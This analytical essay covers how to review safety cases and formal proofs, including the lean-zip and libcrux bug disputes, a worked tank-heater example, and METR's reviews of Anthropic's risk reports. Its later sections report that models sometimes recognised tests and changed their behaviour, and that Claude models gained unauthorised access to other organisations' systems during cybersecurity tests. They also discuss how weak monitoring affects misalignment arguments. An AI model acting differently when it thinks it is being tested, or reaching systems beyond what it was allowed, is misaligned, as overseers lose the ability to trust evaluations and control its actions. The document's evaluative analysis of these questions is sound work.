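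Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that this helps but considers the remaining trusted base huge, because it still includes models of the processor and Linux. Keles wants people to name the properties they verified and everything they trusted, instead of calling software "formally verified". The Ethereum Foundation does something similar in its review of SP1, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. A blog post had claimed the "correctness" of certain processor instructions. The review narrows this claim to soundness and separates the usual assumptions, such as a correct Lean kernel, from the unusual ones.

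### The faults outside the proved part of lean-zip

A team of ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression program, and proved in Lean that compressing any data under 1 GB and then decompressing it returns the original. This theorem would also hold for a program that left the data unchanged, but lean-zip has further proofs about the compression format.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the program. The author removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent testing it would not know that anyone had verified the code. Over about 19 hours, Claude ran the program more than 105 million times. It found no memory errors in the verified code but found two faults elsewhere.

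One bug was in the code that opens ZIP archives, which no theorems covered. When a 156-byte file listed its contents as several exabytes of data, the program tried to reserve that much memory and crashed.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the code that every compiled Lean program relies on while it runs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. The largest value the sum could hold was 2⁶⁴ − 1, so if n was that large, the sum wrapped around to 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes and could write far more data than would fit. This bug affected every version of Lean at the time.

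The two faults call for different responses. The top claim did not cover the archive reader, so a safety case for the whole program would need another sub-claim and another proof. The runtime was part of the trusted base, so the theorem about compression could be true even while the running program overwrote its own memory. A safety case should therefore list the runtime as a premise.

### The dispute over admitted modules in libcrux

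Libcrux is a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen, which has verified parts of it with the proof tool F\*. On 5 February 2026 the firm Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in libcrux and related libraries. One was a message counter that could silently return to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, causing the affected library to reuse numbers that must never repeat.

Cryspen's Karthikeyan Bhargavan replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). Bhargavan acknowledged bugs in a fallback for certain processors and in an unverified wrapper, but wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Bhargavan explains that Cryspen has verified only some modules, that each repository documents which ones, and that users must also trust F\*, the compiler and the system libraries. Bhargavan adds that developers of an older project, HACL\*,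 had twice found mistakes in the specifications.

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, which uses that name for Cryspen, then reported three mistakes in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, a method of exchanging secret keys:

- The specification used the wrong constant for rounding when it expanded compressed numbers. With one-bit compression, 0 expanded to 832 instead of 0.
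- The specification for encryption added polynomials in two different representations without converting one of them first.
- A lemma stated that certain 12-bit values, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit in one bit.

The program was correct in all three places, so the proofs that it matched the incorrect specification should have failed. They didn't, because the build settings made F\* admit the modules involved, which means it accepted their claims without checking the proofs, as if every proof had been replaced with `sorry`. Symbolic Software found no automated script that turned the checks on, yet Cryspen's status table listed the module with the false lemma as verified for correctness.

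Symbolic Software overstates the first mistake when it claims that the specification was wrong for every input at five compression settings. At the 11-bit setting, the two formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs, including 0, though the specification is still wrong for the other 640.

The two sides partly disagree about what "verified code" means. Bhargavan could reply that none of the three mistakes makes the program produce a wrong result. But users who read "verified" in the table would assume that someone had run the proof, and according to Symbolic Software's evidence, nobody had. Bhargavan's post, which predates these findings, also states that every change must pass verification before Cryspen accepts it. That is hard to reconcile with build settings that skip the slowest modules by default.

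Symbolic Software also accuses Cryspen of blocking its account and later adopting its fixes, while Bhargavan asks reviewers to work with the company constructively. Without settling this dispute, users can turn off every exemption in the build settings, run the full verification themselves, and treat any module that still needs an exemption as a premise.

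## Reviewing the premises that no proof checker can test

Once Lean has accepted the theorem about the tank, the reviewer is left with a list of claims about the world, and has to do three things with it:

1. Sort the premises by whether they are measured, modelled, assumed or a matter of expert judgement.
2. For each premise, ask what would defeat it, what evidence bears on it and who gathered that evidence.
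3. Find out which premises the top claim cannot do without, and spend most of the effort on those.

### Sorting the premises

A measured premise rests on observation. A modelled premise comes from an equation or simulation, so it may fail in conditions that nobody tested. An assumed premise has no evidence yet, even if it sounds reasonable. A premise based on expert judgement rests on the opinion of someone with relevant experience, and concerns something that nobody has measured.

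Suppose the top claim is that the contents of the tank come to no harm. The safety case then needs at least two premises besides the three in the theorem. A reviewer's notes might look like this:

| Premise | Kind | What would defeat it | Evidence, and who gathered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first reading is within 0.1 degrees of the truth | Measured | A better thermometer disagrees | A calibration record from the sensor's maker |
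| The push never exceeds 0.5 | Measured | The limiter sticks | 2,000 tests by the heater's supplier |
| The tested tank follows the equation | Modelled | Summer sunlight warms it | A week of readings that the engineer took in March |
| The tank in use is the same as the tested one | Assumed | A contractor changes the insulation | None |
| An error of 1 degree does no harm | Expert judgement | A batch spoils at 0.8 degrees | The opinion of one chemist |

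The last column shows where to look first. The supplier wants the limiter to pass, and readings from March are weak evidence about July.

The reviewer can check whether the proof needs a premise by deleting it and seeing whether Lean still accepts the theorem. Lean usually warns about a hypothesis that a proof never uses, but not about an unused field in a bundle such as `TankPremises`, so listing the premises separately helps. If the proof fails without a premise, a different proof might not need it. To show that the claim itself needs the premise, the reviewer has to describe a case in which the other premises hold but that premise and the claim are both false, such as the heater that sticks at 1.5.

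### How defeaters work

Bloomfield and Rushby's two kinds of defeater need different responses. For example, the premise that the sensor is accurate to within 0.1 degrees rests on the maker's calibration record.

If a more accurate thermometer's reading differs from the sensor's by 0.3 degrees, the difference is a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that the premise is false. The engineer can replace the sensor or weaken the premise to allow an error of up to 0.3 degrees. With the weaker premise, the tank is safe to start only if the sensor's reading is within 0.7 degrees of the target, instead of 0.9.

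If the maker calibrated the sensor at 20 degrees and the tank runs at 80, the mismatch is an undercutting defeater. The sensor may be accurate at 80 degrees, but the calibration record is no longer much evidence of that, so the engineer needs a new calibration.

A defeater can itself be defeated. If the better thermometer turns out to have been touching the heater, its disagreement with the sensor is only weak evidence that the sensor is wrong. The safety case should record this, or the next reviewer will raise the same doubt.

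AI developers face an undercutting defeater when they infer from tests how a model will behave in use. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found its models sometimes recognised a test and changed their behaviour. This makes good test results weaker evidence about ordinary use, but it doesn't make them evidence of bad behaviour. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's main disagreement with the report was about this problem.

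### How doubts about premises combine

Suppose a reviewer is 95 per cent confident in each of the five premises about the tank. If the premises are independent, the probability that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent.

If the premises are not independent, the probability that all five are true could be as low as 75 per cent. This happens when no two premises are ever false together, so that their 5 per cent chances of being false add up to 25 per cent. If all five are false in exactly the same circumstances, the probability is 95 per cent. The derivation is valid in each case, and Lean's acceptance of it does not raise these figures. To be sure of at least 95 per cent however the premises depend on one another, the reviewer would need 99 per cent confidence in each.

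The 77 per cent is the probability that all the argument's premises hold. This differs from the probability that the contents are safe, because the contents may survive even if a premise is false.

Dependence between pieces of evidence weakens an argument much more when they support the same premise. For example, two inspectors who use the same faulty gauge can miss the same fault, and two proof checkers that share a flaw can accept the same invalid proof.

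Attaching a number to every premise and reporting the total can give implausible results. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA showed this in a 2017 paper examining proposed methods, and they found little evidence that practitioners could rely on any of them. The input numbers are also often just opinions. The arithmetic is more useful in reverse, to work out how reliable each premise would have to be and whether anyone could gather enough evidence for that.

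### "No failure was found, so there is none"

Some steps in safety arguments look like classical logic but depend on evidence. A search that finds no faults rules out only those it would have noticed, whereas a proof that none exist rules out all of them. The search is as conclusive as a proof if the list of cases is finite and a reliable program checks every one, but few safety tests meet those conditions.

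Suppose a system passes all of 1,000 randomly chosen tests. At 95 per cent confidence, this rules out failure rates above about 0.3 per cent. If people use the system a million times a day, up to about 3,000 failures a day would still be consistent with the tests. If the testers notice only half of all failures, the limit doubles to about 0.6 per cent. These figures apply only if the tests resemble real use.

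A search can also leave out the cases that matter. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three of the incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that also involved internet access but that the search had missed. Anthropic noticed this set only while gathering material for METR.

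Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The scan is much better evidence than the first search because it covered many transcripts nobody had reason to suspect.

But finding four known incidents is a small test of a scan. A scan that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time, and these four may be easier to find than most, since earlier searches had already found them. Anthropic could test the scan more thoroughly by adding perhaps 100 realistic examples to the transcripts and counting how many it catches.

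### "It is either A or B, and it is not A"

If "A or B" is true and A is false, B follows, even in constructive logic. In a safety argument, the weak point is usually the premise "A or B". Suppose a tank gets too warm and the engineer thinks that either the heater or the sensor is at fault. The heater works, so the engineer replaces the sensor, but the tank gets too warm again on the next sunny afternoon. Excluded middle guarantees only that the heater either is or is not at fault. If it is not, the cause could be the sensor or something the premise left out, such as sunlight.

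METR argued by elimination in a study of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI itself was doing much of the work. METR was right to call this a guess, because ruling out compute leaves other explanations. METR also acknowledged that the acceleration might look too large if Anthropic had understated its earlier progress. Direct evidence, such as how long the same research takes with and without AI, would test the guess better than ruling out one more alternative.

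Two explanations can also both be true. In the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* repeats Nathan Calvin's criticism that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later walked this back. The misconfiguration explains how Claude could reach real systems, but not why it attacked them or whether it noticed that they were real. Somebody has to study the transcripts to answer those questions.

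### What studies of safety arguments have found

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, drew on real safety arguments as well as general lists of fallacies. They sorted the fallacies into eight groups:

- circular reasoning
- diversionary arguments
- fallacious appeals, for example to authority
- mathematical fallacies
- unsupported assertions
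- anecdotal arguments
- omission of key evidence
- linguistic fallacies, such as using one word in two senses

A proof assistant would catch few of these fallacies. It rejects a circular derivation but accepts one whose author has added the conclusion as a hypothesis, and it cannot detect that the author left out an unfavourable test result. The list is most useful as a set of questions for human reviewers, who may still disagree about whether a given passage is fallacious.

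Graydon (2015) asked in the title of a survey whether formal assurance arguments were "a solution in search of a problem". Supporters of formalisation had not shown by experiment that it improves safety arguments enough to justify the cost. Graydon also worried that formalisation could make the arguments worse by limiting their readers to people who know formal logic. Domain experts who don't would then be unable to read the arguments and object to their premises.

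Bloomfield and Rushby argue that, in principle, deductive steps expose hidden assumptions, as they did in the Tokeneer and cyber cases.

These examples show that formalisation can find real gaps, but not that it finds more than a careful reader would in the same time, which was Graydon's point. AI systems have made formal proofs much easier to write since 2015, but formal statements are still not much easier for a tank engineer or a chemist to read. A fair experiment would plant faults in both the derivation and the premises, then give the formal version to one group of reviewers and the prose version to another. I expect the formal group would find more missing side claims but be no better at spotting bad evidence.

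Odu, Belle and colleagues (2025) expressed templates for assurance cases as logical rules and had GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo fill them in for particular systems. The models could produce cases that followed the templates, but they got some of the relationships between parts wrong and did less well than human experts. The team recommended keeping a person involved.

Finding objections may suit language models better, because a person can discard the bad ones. In *CoDefeater* (2024), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues asked models for objections, called defeaters, to claims in the assurance cases of two systems. The models found some defeaters that experts had already identified, as well as plausible new ones. In 2025, Gohar and colleagues reviewed 20 years of literature and sorted real defeaters into seven categories, which people or models could use as a checklist.

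These experiments used models that are several generations old, so they probably underestimate what current ones can do. They also don't test the hardest part of a review. A model working from the text of a safety case can suggest that the tank's insulation may have changed, but somebody still has to inspect the insulation.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has published safety arguments about its own models since October 2025. That month, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low" in a 186-page report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

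Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the misalignment argument into eight numbered claims and lists several limitations, so readers can easily match the premises with the doubts about them. "Pervasive" misalignment would affect a model's behaviour in general, while "context-dependent" misalignment would appear only in some situations.

| Claim | What could defeat it | Who raised the doubt |
|---|---|---|
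| 1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | They are more capable than Anthropic believes, or capabilities jump suddenly with scale | Anthropic |
| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | The models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes | Anthropic |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low | Some forms are harder to find and more harmful than expected | Anthropic |
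| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Monitoring is weaker than the public evidence suggests | METR |

Claim 7, that Anthropic has considered enough ways for harm to occur, plays the same role as `complete` in the Lean theorem. The claim is largely a matter of expert judgement, because nobody can measure how many possibilities a list leaves out.

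Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four lines of argument: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the training these models received, and an assessment of their behaviour. Together these would be strong support if they were independent, but if models can recognise tests, both the behavioural assessment and any experience with earlier models that came from similar tests are weaker.

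On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

METR's conclusion therefore depends mostly on Claim 1. METR would still have its main reason to think the risk was low if Claims 3 and 5 were false, but not if the models were more capable than they seemed. The conclusion also won't apply for long, since Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable, and a more capable successor would need a new argument even if its training and safeguards stayed the same.

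METR nevertheless called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". One reason was that METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Another was that the internal version of the report included examples, which Anthropic had left out of the public one, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

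A conclusion can be probably true even if the argument for it gives it little support. Suppose a reader starts out 90 per cent confident that the risk is low, and the company's methods give the answer "low" 95 per cent of the time when it is. If they would also give that answer 80 per cent of the time when the risk is high, the report should raise the reader's confidence only to about 91 per cent. If they would make that mistake only 10 per cent of the time, confidence should rise to about 99 per cent. These invented numbers show why METR's doubt about the methods matters so much. To answer it, Anthropic would have to show that its methods catch misalignment that researchers have deliberately put into some models, when the testers don't know which ones.

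Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the publication review. The review is thus an independent judgement of the argument, but it relies on evidence that Anthropic selected and gathered.

### Who can check the evidence

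METR had more access when it reviewed another part of Anthropic's argument, on the risk from AI systems that automate research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 edition, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that this risk was very low. The claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Employees know better than outsiders what the models can do, but 16 people at one company may make the same mistakes.

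By August, Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had saturated, meaning the models' scores were too close to the top to show further improvement. When this happens, a premise that was based on measurement can depend on expert judgement again, even though nobody has edited the safety case.

For the August edition, METR saw a private version of the report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Scripps News reports that METR also thought the public report understated how much Anthropic's progress was accelerating. A reviewer who saw only the public version would have had little chance of discovering this.

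Outsiders cannot easily check METR's conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The trade-off may be reasonable, but everyone outside the two organisations has to rely on METR's judgement for premises that METR examined against data.

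Some premises need only a routine test. In August Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in the classifiers meant to catch requests about chemical and biological weapons. A company can check for such gaps by sending known test requests through every route each day and raising an alarm if one gets past the classifiers.

OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had also introduced safety cases, and that it would require a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. Each move can make an earlier premise false. For example, the premise "Only trained employees can send requests to the model" may be well supported during staff use, but it becomes false on release.
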